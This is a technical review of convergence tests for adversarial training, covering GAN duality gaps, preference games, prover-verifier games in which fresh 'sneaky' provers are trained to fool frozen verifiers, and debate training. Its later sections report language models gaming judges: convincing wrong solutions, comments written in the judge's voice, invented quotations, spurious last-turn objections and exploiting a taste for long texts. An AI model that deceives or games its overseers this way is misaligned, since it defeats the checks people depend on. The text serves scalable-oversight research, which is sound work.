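The evidence from the image datasets is weaker than it looks, because the perturbations were 2.5 to 50 times larger in the diverging runs than in the converging ones. The estimate rises with perturbation size even when a GAN has converged, so some of the contrast may come from the difference in size. Sidheekh and colleagues scale the perturbation to the spread of the network's weights, which differs between runs. On the ring dataset, they compared runs with different outcomes at the same perturbation sizes, and the estimate rose much more steeply for the failed runs. A developer using this method should choose the rule for setting the perturbation size in advance and report the estimate at several sizes.

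### A gap for games with a leader

The opposite error is also possible, where the ordinary gap is above zero even though the GAN works. Training can settle at a useful point that is not a Nash equilibrium, as it did for the GANs of Berard and colleagues. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan saw the same in a GAN that had converged on CIFAR-10 and produced good images. When they continued to train only the generator, its loss fell, so the gap was above zero, but the images got worse.

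Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, changed the measure to allow for this. In the proximal duality gap, a generator that considers a change has to expect the discriminator to respond. The discriminator may move to a new version, but pays a penalty of λ times the squared distance from its current one:

$$V^{\lambda}(D, G) = \max_{\tilde D}\ V(\tilde D, G) - \lambda\,\|\tilde D - D\|^2.$$

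The first term of the gap stays the same, and the second uses $V^{\lambda}$ instead of $V$. With a very large λ, the discriminator cannot respond and the measure becomes the ordinary gap. With λ = 0, the discriminator can respond freely, and the measure is zero at a Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader.

The game f = −½x² + 2xy − (3/2)y², with the minimiser x as leader, has such an equilibrium at the origin. If x is limited to the range from −1 to 1, the ordinary gap there is 0.5. If y may respond with penalty λ, its best response to a move x is y = x/(1.5 + λ), and the value becomes

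$$x^2\left(\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

This is never negative for any λ up to 0.5, so x cannot gain by moving and the proximal gap is 0. With λ = 10, the proximal gap is about 0.41, close to the ordinary gap of 0.5.

Sidheekh and colleagues proved that the proximal gap is at least the divergence between the real and generated data, minus the smallest divergence the generator's class of networks can achieve. In their experiments they used λ = 0.1 and approximated each response by the discriminator with 20 training steps. They trained two kinds of GAN on three image datasets until the images were good. The ordinary gap did not reflect the improvement, while the proximal gap settled close to zero. For one of the two GANs, they compared both gaps with FID over the course of training:

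| Dataset | Correlation of ordinary gap with FID | Correlation of proximal gap with FID |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.26 | 0.70 |

At the end of training, the proximal gap was near zero for any λ between 0.01 and 1. It rose sharply once λ passed about 10 for the GANs trained on photographs and faces, but only at about 10,000 for the GAN trained on digits, which suggests that the digit GAN ended closer to a Nash equilibrium.

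The proximal gap depends less on the current discriminator as λ shrinks. At λ = 0 the current discriminator has no effect, because the formula replaces it with the best possible one. That suits a GAN, whose developer usually keeps only the generator. In a zero-sum game where the verifier should lead, the matching gap depends only on how the verifier does against the prover that is worst for it. A developer who deploys both players still needs the ordinary gap or a separate test of the other player.

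### Preference games between language models

Language-model researchers mostly use the duality gap in preference games. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each response a single score, and the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference in scores. Like Elo ratings, these scores cannot represent the cycles that can occur in the combined preferences of many people. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the scores with a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the probability that a person, or a preference model, prefers its response.

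At a Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. The game is symmetric, so the gap of a policy π depends only on its strongest opponent:

$$\text{DG}(\pi) = 2 \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \text{ preferred to } \pi) - 1.$$

If some policy is preferred to π 60 per cent of the time and none does better, the gap is 0.2.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) aims to minimise this gap, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same measure to image diffusion models. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, calls a small gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". The gap is measured only against the preferences that define the game, so a small gap is not evidence that the preferred responses are true.

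Several papers prove that the duality gap shrinks. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) bounds it for one prompt at a time. Its method samples N candidate responses and computes a policy over them from estimated preferences. If N is large enough, the gap is at most five times the paper's bound on the error in those estimates.

In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) prove a bound on the duality gap of the latest policy in training. The proven bounds for four earlier methods (SPO, SPPO, INPO and ONPO) apply only to the average of all past policies. The EGPO bound is for a game in which each player is penalized, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. The main part of the bound shrinks by a constant factor with each update, until the bound reaches a floor set by the noise in the preference estimates.

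The bound is of little use at the scale of a language model, because the number of updates required to shrink its main term grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible responses. With β = 0.1, cutting that term to a tenth takes nearly 500 updates for ten possible responses and about 46,000 for a thousand, and a language model can write vastly more than a thousand. Even with only ten responses, bringing the floor below 0.01 would take about 7 million comparisons per response at every update. Real training may do far better than these worst-case figures, but the theorem cannot replace a measurement.

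A policy with a small gap in the penalised game may also have a larger one in the original. Zhou and colleagues show that the two gaps differ by at most 2β times the logarithm of the number of responses when the reference policy chooses all responses equally often. With ten responses and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.46, so a policy with a penalised gap of zero could still lose up to 73 per cent of comparisons to another policy. With β = 0.01, the limit is about 52 per cent.

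Zhou and colleagues measured the gap only in simulated games with random preferences. In one set, the policy was a table of probabilities for 10 responses, and in the other it was a small neural network choosing among 100. With the table policy and exact updates, EGPO's penalised gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. The gap for Nash-MD, an earlier method, also fell steadily but levelled off at a higher value.

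They then trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with roughly 2 billion weights, using another fine-tuned copy of it to judge preferences. They reported win rates instead of a duality gap. They compared every checkpoint with the reference model, kept the two best from each method, and played those against each other. EGPO's checkpoints won 77 per cent of comparisons with the reference model and more than half against every rival checkpoint.

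These win rates give lower bounds on the gap. The Nash-MD checkpoint from epoch 8 lost 56 per cent of its comparisons with an EGPO checkpoint, so its gap on those prompts is at least 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. The EGPO checkpoints beat every rival in the table, so the table gives no lower bound above zero for their gap. Estimating the gap of an EGPO checkpoint would require freezing it and training a copy of the model against it. One copy would be enough because the game is symmetric.

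## Fresh provers trained against a frozen verifier

Researchers studying prover-verifier games have already run the kind of test that an EGPO checkpoint would need. They freeze a verifier, train a new sneaky prover against it, and count the training steps until the prover reliably fools the verifier. This count, the steps to exploit, measures how hard the verifier is to fool, while a score at the end of training would show only whether the prover succeeded.

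Freezing the verifier also reproduces the order of play in a verifier-leading equilibrium. The fresh prover approximates the best response but, like any trained exploiter, may be weaker.

### Running the test

1. Save the verifier's weights at the end of a training round and stop updating them.
2. Start a new prover from the base model. It plays only the sneaky role and shares no weights with the prover from the training run.
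3. Choose a reward, which usually favours solutions that are both wrong and convincing.
4. Before training starts, fix a success rule and a budget, meaning the largest number of steps the prover may take.
5. Train the prover, and check at regular intervals whether its solutions to unseen problems meet the success rule.
6. Record the first step at which they do, or record that the budget ran out.

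The developer then repeats the test with the same settings on verifiers from other rounds, since a different learning rate or batch size would change the count by itself.

The new weights matter because one network often plays both the helpful and the sneaky role during training. The sneaky role may then take longer to succeed only because training for the helpful role pulls the shared weights the other way. Training a new prover only in the sneaky role rules out this explanation.

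The success rule depends on knowing which solutions are wrong. This is easy for mathematics problems with known answers, but harder when the attacker changes one step in a long argument. *SPC* (2025), which trains a critic against a sneaky generator, has a language model finish the solution many times from the original step and from the altered one. It treats the altered step as wrong only if at least 75 per cent of the completions from the original step reach a correct answer and none from the altered step do.

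### When the budget runs out

Suppose five fresh provers attack the same verifier with a budget of 8,000 steps each. Three succeed, after 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 steps, and two are still failing when the budget runs out. Statisticians call the last two results censored because the developer knows only that these provers need more than 8,000 steps, and they might never succeed.

Censoring makes averages misleading. Leaving out the two failures gives an average of 5,000 steps, and counting them as 8,000 gives 6,200, but the true average is higher than both. The median is safer because it is 7,000 here whatever the two failing provers would have done with more training. If a third prover had failed, the developer would know only that the median is above 8,000.

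A few failed attacks are also weak evidence. If each attack has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within the budget, three independent attacks will all fail about one time in twenty. So three failures don't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, that most such attacks would work.

Censored results can't show a trend either. If the verifiers from four successive rounds all survive 8,000 steps, they may be getting more robust, staying the same or getting weaker. To find out, a developer has to raise the budget until some attacks succeed, or use a stronger attack.

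### The OpenAI experiments

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published the main example of this test. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to a set of grade-school mathematics problems, then gave half to the prover and half to the verifier so that the two never trained on the same problem. In each round, the verifier first trains on earlier provers' solutions, learning to score correct solutions to a problem above incorrect ones. The prover then trains against that verifier.

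Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the mixture of solutions that the verifier learns from changes. The rounds are comparable because every prover starts with the same ability and every verifier gets the same amount of training. If a later verifier takes longer to fool, the likely cause is the data it learned from. The old solutions in the mixture also train the verifier to keep its defences against earlier attacks.

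The researchers compared three rewards for the prover. The signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward puts convincingness first, and it gave the best results in training. The correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward puts the assigned role first. The goodharting reward is just the verifier's score, and its name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A sneaky prover would receive:

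| Sneaky prover's solution | SRC | CGC | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, above-average score | Score above average | Score | Score |
| Wrong, below-average score | −1 | Score | Score |
| Correct, above-average score | Minus the score above average | −2 | Score |
| Correct, below-average score | −1 | −2 | Score |

Within each training round, both roles became more convincing to the verifier. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and in the main runs the round ended at that point. With each successive round, the sneaky role needed more steps before less than 10 per cent of its answers were correct. To check that shared weights were not causing this slowdown, Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky-only provers against the saved verifiers, using each of the three rewards.

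An SRC or CGC attack counted as successful once 95 per cent of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. For a goodharting attack, the prover's accuracy had to fall below 20 per cent. Against a verifier that nobody could fool, the goodharting prover would become more accurate, since correct solutions would earn the highest scores. If its accuracy collapses, it has found wrong solutions that score higher than correct ones.

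The steps to exploit rose over five rounds, numbered 0 to 4, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. The outcome depended heavily on the verifier's size, measured by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with poorly legible solutions |
| One thousandth | SRC and goodharting attacks kept finding exploits until round 4 |
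| One hundredth | No attack found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds |

The result at one hundredth is the best published evidence that a verifier can become hard to fool. The attacks in round 0 succeeded, which shows that the attackers could learn an exploit when an easy one existed. But every later attack is censored, so the experiment can't show whether the verifier kept improving after round 1.

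The rise at one thousandth is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions at this size based on whether robustness rose from round to round. Some of the rise may come from that choice. They used the same mixture at the other sizes without retuning it, so the results there don't have this problem.

They could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused the failures at the smallest and largest verifier sizes, but they suspect more fundamental causes. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all. When the verifier is as large as the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

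They also tested the verifiers without training an attacker. From a set of n solutions to the same problem, half of them correct, they took the one the verifier scored highest. A verifier that scored at random would pick a correct solution half the time, and a larger n gives more chances for an unusually convincing wrong solution to score highest. The chosen solutions were correct more often in later rounds. This test only requires sampling solutions, but it covers only mistakes the helpful prover happens to make.

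### When later verifiers were easier to fool

With the CGC reward, by contrast, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again from round 5. The drop shows that the verifiers became easier to fool over those early rounds, at least for the prover in that run, even though they had learned from more attacks.

Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell correct solutions from wrong ones by style alone. The verifier would then have learned little about mathematics, and a sneaky prover in the next round could fool it by copying the helpful style. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky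 one, so 0.5 means it is guessing.

With the SRC reward, the score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the CGC reward, the two kinds of solution remained easy to tell apart throughout training. This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The researchers add that the CGC settings may have been poor or the verifier may have needed more rounds. A developer can run the same check, and a high score may mean that the verifier's accuracy depends on style.

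The researchers also did whole training runs with the goodharting reward, in which the prover had no assigned role. The number of steps before the prover's accuracy collapsed generally rose over the rounds, though it sometimes fell for the verifier at one thousandth. When they attacked verifiers from these runs with SRC and CGC provers, robustness rose in some cases but not in others, so training against one kind of attack did not reliably make verifiers harder to fool with another.

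The exploits that remained in the SRC runs were subtler. GPT-4 rated the validity of portions of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, and over the rounds the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low. Human contractors working under a time limit also became less accurate at spotting these errors, though this was a pilot study with design flaws. Reading a few wrong solutions therefore can't replace running the attack, because a person is more likely to miss the error in later rounds.

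### Optimising the proof directly

Anil and colleagues used frozen verifiers earlier, on much smaller networks. They argue that a verifier's accuracy during training is a poor guide, because the verifier may be relying on a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. First, they continued training the existing prover, which was therefore not strictly a fresh one. Second, they dropped the prover's network and optimised its messages directly with L-BFGS, a gradient-based method that also estimates curvature.

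In one task, the verifier had to work out the value of a bit from a message consisting of one of 16 symbols. The prover was trained to make it answer 1 every time, but could send the symbol "1" only if the bit was 1. In the other, the verifier looked at small patches of an image to decide whether the image contained a blue or a red plus sign, and the prover advised it where to look. The experiments compared verifiers trained in the prover-verifier game with verifiers trained alongside a fully cooperative prover.

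All the verifiers accepted every true claim. The cooperatively trained ones also accepted every false claim, under both attacks and in both tasks. The verifiers from the game accepted none, except that the plus-sign verifier scored 0.99 instead of 1 against directly optimised messages. (The paper calls this measure precision in some places and specificity in others. Only specificity, the share of false claims rejected, can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.)

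These attacks are less affected by censoring than the OpenAI ones. L-BFGS almost always converged before reaching its limit of 300 steps, so more steps would not have helped, though a different starting message might have. The method needs messages that can change smoothly, so it does not apply directly to language models, whose messages are sequences of separate words.

The plus-sign results don't show that training had converged. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four random seeds. The game can therefore produce a sound verifier, but a developer who stopped at an arbitrary step might get a worse one. The verifier had also reached a perfect score against the further-trained prover long before the reported checkpoint, so that attack alone would not have distinguished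 later checkpoints.

### A reproduction that stopped at round 4

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) reproduced the OpenAI training with small open models, using Llama-2 7B for the provers and Qwen2 1.5B for the verifiers. They changed several details, and gave the sneaky prover the true answer to each problem because training was too slow without it.

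As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through each round. In round 4, the sneaky prover trained for eight passes through the data without matching the helpful prover's scores, so Kim and Lee stopped the run. The result is a censored observation. The verifier may have become sound, or the sneaky prover may have been too weak to find an exploit or needed more time.

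Kim and Lee trained the sneaky prover with rank-1 LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns only a very restricted adjustment to them. This restriction may not have mattered, since they cite recent results that support the choice for reinforcement learning. A developer could check by training a fresh sneaky prover against the saved round-4 verifier with a higher rank and a larger budget.

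The main experiment is designed to avoid the original method's loss of accuracy. A solver first trains only to get answers right. A translator then rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check, while a sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. The game's equilibria correspond to faithful translators, which keep the solver's answer, and verifiers that accept every correct translation and reject every wrong solution.

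The researchers trained this game for eight rounds. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 per cent of test problems, and its accuracy was 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.0 for the solver and 22.3 for the reproduced prover. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the verifier had become more robust. But they plot training curves for only those two rounds, and the step counts come from the training rounds, not from separately trained attackers. The high faithfulness is good evidence about the translator, but little evidence about whether someone could fool the verifier.

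### Runs without a trained attacker

Other recent work tests verifiers in less demanding ways. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers for eight rounds to decide whether Python programs were correct. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug into each faulty program. Several of their game designs made the verifier more accurate than one trained alone, by around 11 per cent in the best two cases.

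To estimate the worst case, they sampled ten exchanges for each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most designs did much better on this measure than the verifier trained alone. The count includes only persistent mistakes, because a verifier that is wrong about a program half the time would be wrong ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The exchanges also used the provers from training, so a new prover might find mistakes that those provers had missed.

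In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, verifiers trained alone or in a debate also tended to accept too few programs. The training method made this worse because it used only exchanges in which the verifier had guessed correctly, so a verifier that mostly rejected programs trained mainly on rejections. Replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true answer, especially early in training, reduced the problem.

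*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) used prompts instead of training. Its prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the correct answer to each of 198 hard science questions but argued for a wrong one. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 6.1 per cent of runs. The rate was 9.1 per cent when the researchers also told the prover to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model, but the difference is within sampling error. These figures are like the measurement taken before training starts in a fresh-prover test, and the researchers note that they don't cover every adaptive prover.

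### Harder to fool is not impossible to fool

Any successful attack, however late, shows that the verifier is not sound. If a fresh prover takes 1,000 steps to fool the first verifier and twice as many for each later one, it will need about a million steps by round 10, but it will still succeed. The rising count is therefore evidence that training is making progress, and also evidence that it has not yet reached the honest equilibrium. Four invented runs show how a developer could read the counts:

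| Steps to exploit in rounds 0 to 3 | What they suggest |
|---|---|
| 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 | The verifier is improving but is still exploitable |
| 1,000, 3,000, 3,000, 3,000 | Training has stalled, or each verifier closes one weakness and opens another |
| 4,000, 2,000, 1,500, 3,000 | Later verifiers have lost some robustness |
| 1,000, then more than 8,000 each time | Training may have converged, or the attack may be too weak |

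Playing the saved sneaky provers from earlier rounds against each new verifier can help separate the two explanations in the second row. If an old prover succeeds again, the verifier has forgotten a defence. If none does, but a fresh prover still succeeds after 3,000 steps, training is either creating new weaknesses in the verifier or failing to close all the old ones.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model against a learned verifier amounts to attacking it, and that a capable enough model will eventually break any fixed verifier. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but few results from adversarial training contradict it. The number of steps to exploit can still support a narrower claim, such as that an attacker with the same base model and 8,000 steps will probably fail. Kirchner and colleagues make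 this kind of claim when they interpret the trend as a rise in the compute an attacker would need.

The fresh-prover test also checks only half of the equilibrium, because a verifier that rejects everything could survive every attack. In *RL Tango* (2025), where a generator and a verifier train together cooperatively, the verifier quickly collapsed to always answering "incorrect" until the researchers reweighted its rewards. According to *$V_1$* (2026), the generator may also collapse and start to write empty solutions, which the verifier can easily reject for a high reward.

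The success rule in the OpenAI experiments catches a verifier that gives every solution the same score, since a wrong solution then scores as high as a correct one, but a rule with a fixed cut-off, such as accepting fewer than 5 per cent of wrong solutions, does not. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies a prover-verifier game to classification, counts the verifier as sound when it declines to answer, so the paper also reports completeness, the share of cases in which a helpful prover leads the verifier to the right label. Developers should report soundness and completeness for every frozen verifier.

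The OpenAI provers probably did worse than they could have in the helpful role. Kim and Lee put their accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 for a model trained only to be correct. In the theoretical game, any correct solution earns a helpful prover more than any wrong one. A prover that kept its own correct solutions and used the other model's solutions to the remaining problems would therefore earn more, so the pair was not at an equilibrium of that game. This argument may not hold for the SRC reward, which puts convincingness first.

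### Giving the attacker every advantage

A weak attacker makes a verifier look robust, so the developer should make the attacker's task as easy as possible. If a sneaky prover is given the true answer, as in Kim and Lee's work, it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. It can also write a mostly correct solution and change one thing. In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The sneaky translator of round 8 correctly calculates that 126 books were lent today, but gives 126 as the total instead of 168.

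The attacker can also start from a complete correct solution. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the generator receives a correct reasoning step and learns to corrupt it so that the other model still accepts it. In *SPC*, the sneaky generator learns from examples how to write wrong steps before it plays against the critic. Both methods give the attacker early successes to learn from that it might never find by chance.

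Developers can also give the fresh prover an advantage by training it for longer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) includes a baseline attack that trains for three times the number of steps that gives the best ordinary performance. A similar multiple is a sensible minimum. Before claiming convergence, a developer should also continue some of the failed attacks for much longer and start some attackers from the sneaky prover that came closest to success.

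Because robustness transfers only partly between kinds of attack, the developer should use several rewards and report the lowest step count. If an SRC attacker succeeds after 3,000 steps, a goodharting attacker after 5,000 and a CGC attacker not at all, the verifier's steps to exploit are 3,000. This minimum tends to fall as the number of attacks grows, so every round needs the same number of attacks.

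Averages can hide an exploit that works on only some problems. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions score 2 on average, while a sneaky prover's wrong solutions score 2 on a tenth of the problems and −1 on the rest. The sneaky average is −0.7, so the attack fails the OpenAI success rule, even though the verifier is fooled on one problem in ten. Hammond and Adam-Day show that an equilibrium of the one-message game of Anil and colleagues no longer guarantees a sound verifier once the game's limits on the players' strategies are relaxed. Their own game gives that guarantee by scoring the players on their worst problem instead of their average. In the same spirit, a developer can also report the share of problems on which the attacker succeeds, and count a problem as lost if any of several attempts succeeds.

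The threshold can also change between rounds. Suppose the helpful prover's solutions score 1.0 on average in round 2, and the sneaky prover's wrong solutions match that after 3,000 steps. If the helpful prover's average rises to 1.5 in round 3, the sneaky prover may need 5,000 steps to match it, even though the verifier scores wrong solutions exactly as before. To rule this out, the developer can set the threshold from a fixed collection of correct solutions that each new verifier scores.

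## Convergence evidence in published debate training

Researchers who train debaters have mostly relied on matches between checkpoints, ratings and training curves, rather than on fresh opponents like those in the prover-verifier experiments. The most detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both Alice and Bob. Their frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a smaller model that could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker problem-solver for most of the run.

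The problems have known answers, which the researchers used for measurement but not for training. They could track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose Alice solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 63 of her correct solutions and 12 of her wrong ones. Her average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.53. If she learns to sound more certain and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, her reward rises to 0.93 and the coefficient falls to 0.33, although she still solves only 70 problems.

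Something like this happened when Alice trained without Bob. She began to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an absent Bob, and about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell from its peak. When Bob trained alongside her, accuracy climbed more slowly, reached a higher peak and stayed there:

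| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge's rewards and verified ones. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

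The accuracy curve stays flat after its peak, which is evidence for the persistence condition, but only for Alice's accuracy. That accuracy could stay the same even if the players kept cycling through the same arguments.

### Matches between neighbouring checkpoints

Kenton and colleagues built a partial cross-play matrix for a run with critiques of up to 100 words. They paired each player with opponents from the same point in training and from 5 per cent of training earlier and later. Later Alices won more often against the same Bob until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and later Bobs did better against the same Alice until about 25 per cent. After that, neither player gained consistently. They conclude that both may have stopped improving, which fits the plateau in accuracy at around 40 per cent of training, and they saw no clear cycling.

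Unlike a self-play score, these matches show that both players were learning early in the run. But the matrix covers only a narrow band of pairings. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 5 per cent of the run, the band would contain 61 of the 441 (21 × 21) possible pairings.

An invented two-role relative of the disc game shows what the band can miss. Each player's style of argument is a direction on a compass, and Alice's win rate is 50 per cent plus 20 points times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Alice therefore wants to point the same way as Bob, and Bob wants to point away from her. Suppose Bob starts a quarter-turn clockwise of Alice. If both follow their gradients at the same speed, they turn clockwise together for ever, a quarter-turn apart, and the self-play score stays at 50 per cent. If a full circle takes 40 per cent of training, a fixed Bob would see these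 results:

| Alice's checkpoint relative to Bob's | Alice's win rate |
|---|---|
| 5% of training earlier | 36% |
| Same point | 50% |
| 5% later | 64% |
| 10% later | 70% |
| 20% later | 50% |
| 30% later | 30% |

Bob's later checkpoints also do better against a fixed Alice. A matrix that only pairs checkpoints within 5 per cent of training of each other would therefore show both players improving throughout a run in which neither makes any progress. Later checkpoints would lose only to opponents more than 20 per cent of training away.

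The first part of the DeepMind run looks like this too, but there is independent evidence that the progress was real. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems rose over the same period. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, a change that would probably help him win more often against any Alice.

The lack of consistent gains in the later part of the run is evidence against a large, regular cycle, which would keep producing them. A slow or shallow cycle could still be present. If a full cycle took the whole of training and moved the win rate by only 5 points instead of 20, a checkpoint 5 per cent of training later would gain about 1.5 points. Detecting that gain in a single pairing, at two standard errors, would take more than 4,000 debates.

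The band also contains no match between a late Alice and an early Bob, so it can't show whether Alice has forgotten defences she learned earlier. Late in training, Bob often objected to ambiguities in the wording of a problem. An Alice who has learned to guard against such objections may have lost a defence she needed earlier.

### A plateau could still be a stall

After the gains stopped, the matches would look the same whether neither player had anything left to gain or both had stopped finding improvements. One sign that there was still room to improve is that the run that rewarded correct answers started from the same model and ended 2.6 points more accurate. Suppose the judge votes for 90 per cent of correct solutions and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Solving the extra problems would then raise Alice's win rate by 2.6 × 0.6, or about 1.6 points, which is small enough to meet the gain condition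 with ε set at two points. An imperfect judge makes the win rate less sensitive to accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy needs a smaller ε.

The model from the verified-reward run could also serve as an exploiter without further training. If it won more often than the debate-trained Alice against the same frozen Bob, that would prove Alice could still improve against Bob. It might also lose, since it wasn't trained to convince a judge.

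Bob's reward levelled off early as well, and Kenton and colleagues investigated whether he could do better. They do not report training a fresh exploiter against a frozen debate checkpoint. In their closest experiment, they trained only Bob, against solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash, with rewards based on the true answers. In one version, Bob had to say whether the solution was correct, and he learned to do this reasonably well on held-out problems. In the other, he earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too noisy or may change its verdict too rarely.

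So Bob can tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and he probably struggles to convince the judge. But the experiment doesn't bound Alice's exploitability, because the frozen solutions did not come from the debate-trained Alice, and Bob was rewarded for supporting a correct solution. In the actual debate game, he is rewarded for persuading the judge to reject it.

A proper test would freeze Alice at several points, such as 40, 60 and 100 per cent of training, and train a new Bob against each version with the original reward and word limit. If the new Bob wins clearly more often than the old one, the old Bob had stalled. Kenton and colleagues warn that the two roles may interfere, so training the new Bob only as a critic would show whether shared weights had held the old one back. They also say deployment would keep only Alice's first answer, so her exploitability matters more than Bob's.

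Runs that start with different prompts and end with similar results are also evidence of convergence, though weaker. The DeepMind team gave Bob a prompt that told him either to confirm correct solutions or to argue against them, and he became the same nitpicking critic in both cases. When Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore it and reached a similar peak accuracy. The end point is therefore less likely to be the result of a particular prompt, although all the runs began from the same weights.

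The starting prompt mattered more with a weaker judge, which had its reasoning turned off and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. When Bob's prompt told him to mislead this judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than with the ordinary prompt. The judge never sees the debaters' prompts, so both runs trained on the same game, whose equilibria all have the same value. If two such runs settle at different average win rates, which a developer can check from the logs, at least one has not converged.

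The judge's verdicts also give a reason to doubt that the main debate runs had converged. Their correlation with the truth held up for much longer than without Bob, but it did decline. The researchers found that it declined at a similar rate to that of a weakened judge in debates where Alice could reply to Bob. If the judge is slowly getting worse, the players are probably still changing, perhaps too slowly for the change to show up in matches between neighbouring checkpoints.

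### Critics who learn to fool the judge

All of these debate results depend on a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, Bob wrote much longer critiques and soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. Bob's strategy was much the same as that of the debaters in the invented game where the longer argument wins.

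When one player dominates like this, the other can stop improving. If each of the judge's eight votes went to Alice independently with probability 0.02, about 85 per cent of her solutions would receive no votes (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). Those solutions would all earn the same reward, so training could not favour the good ones over the bad. Bob's reward would be high and flat. The pair might even be close to an equilibrium, if Alice could write no solution that would survive a long critique. A developer who checked only how much either player could gain by changing strategy would then accept a run in which the judge's votes no longer depend on whether a solution is correct.

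Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty, restored the balance between Alice and Bob, but any claim of convergence covers only critics who write short texts. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. Training a fresh Bob against the same frozen Alice at each limit would measure how much Alice's exploitability increases with critique length.

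The limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly, and it doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question.

A concurrent project had similar trouble. According to Kenton and colleagues, it trained a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems that the model could already mostly solve, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the version with the most turns, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

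In that version, the weaker judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected correct solutions. The solver's accuracy curve did not show this. With a stronger judge, the decline was slower and less extreme. Curves that are still changing show that a run has not converged, but not whether it is drifting or partway through a long cycle. For example, a solver might learn to withstand the final-turn reversal, and the critic might then go back to its earlier objections.

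It is also unclear how much the critic needs to train. In preliminary DeepMind runs, debate against a frozen critic did no better than training Alice alone. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment, which imitated training by selecting the best of many sampled arguments, found no measurable gain in accuracy from optimising the critic. If a frozen critic is good enough, the solver faces a fixed opponent, and developers can judge the solver's convergence much as they would a single model's.

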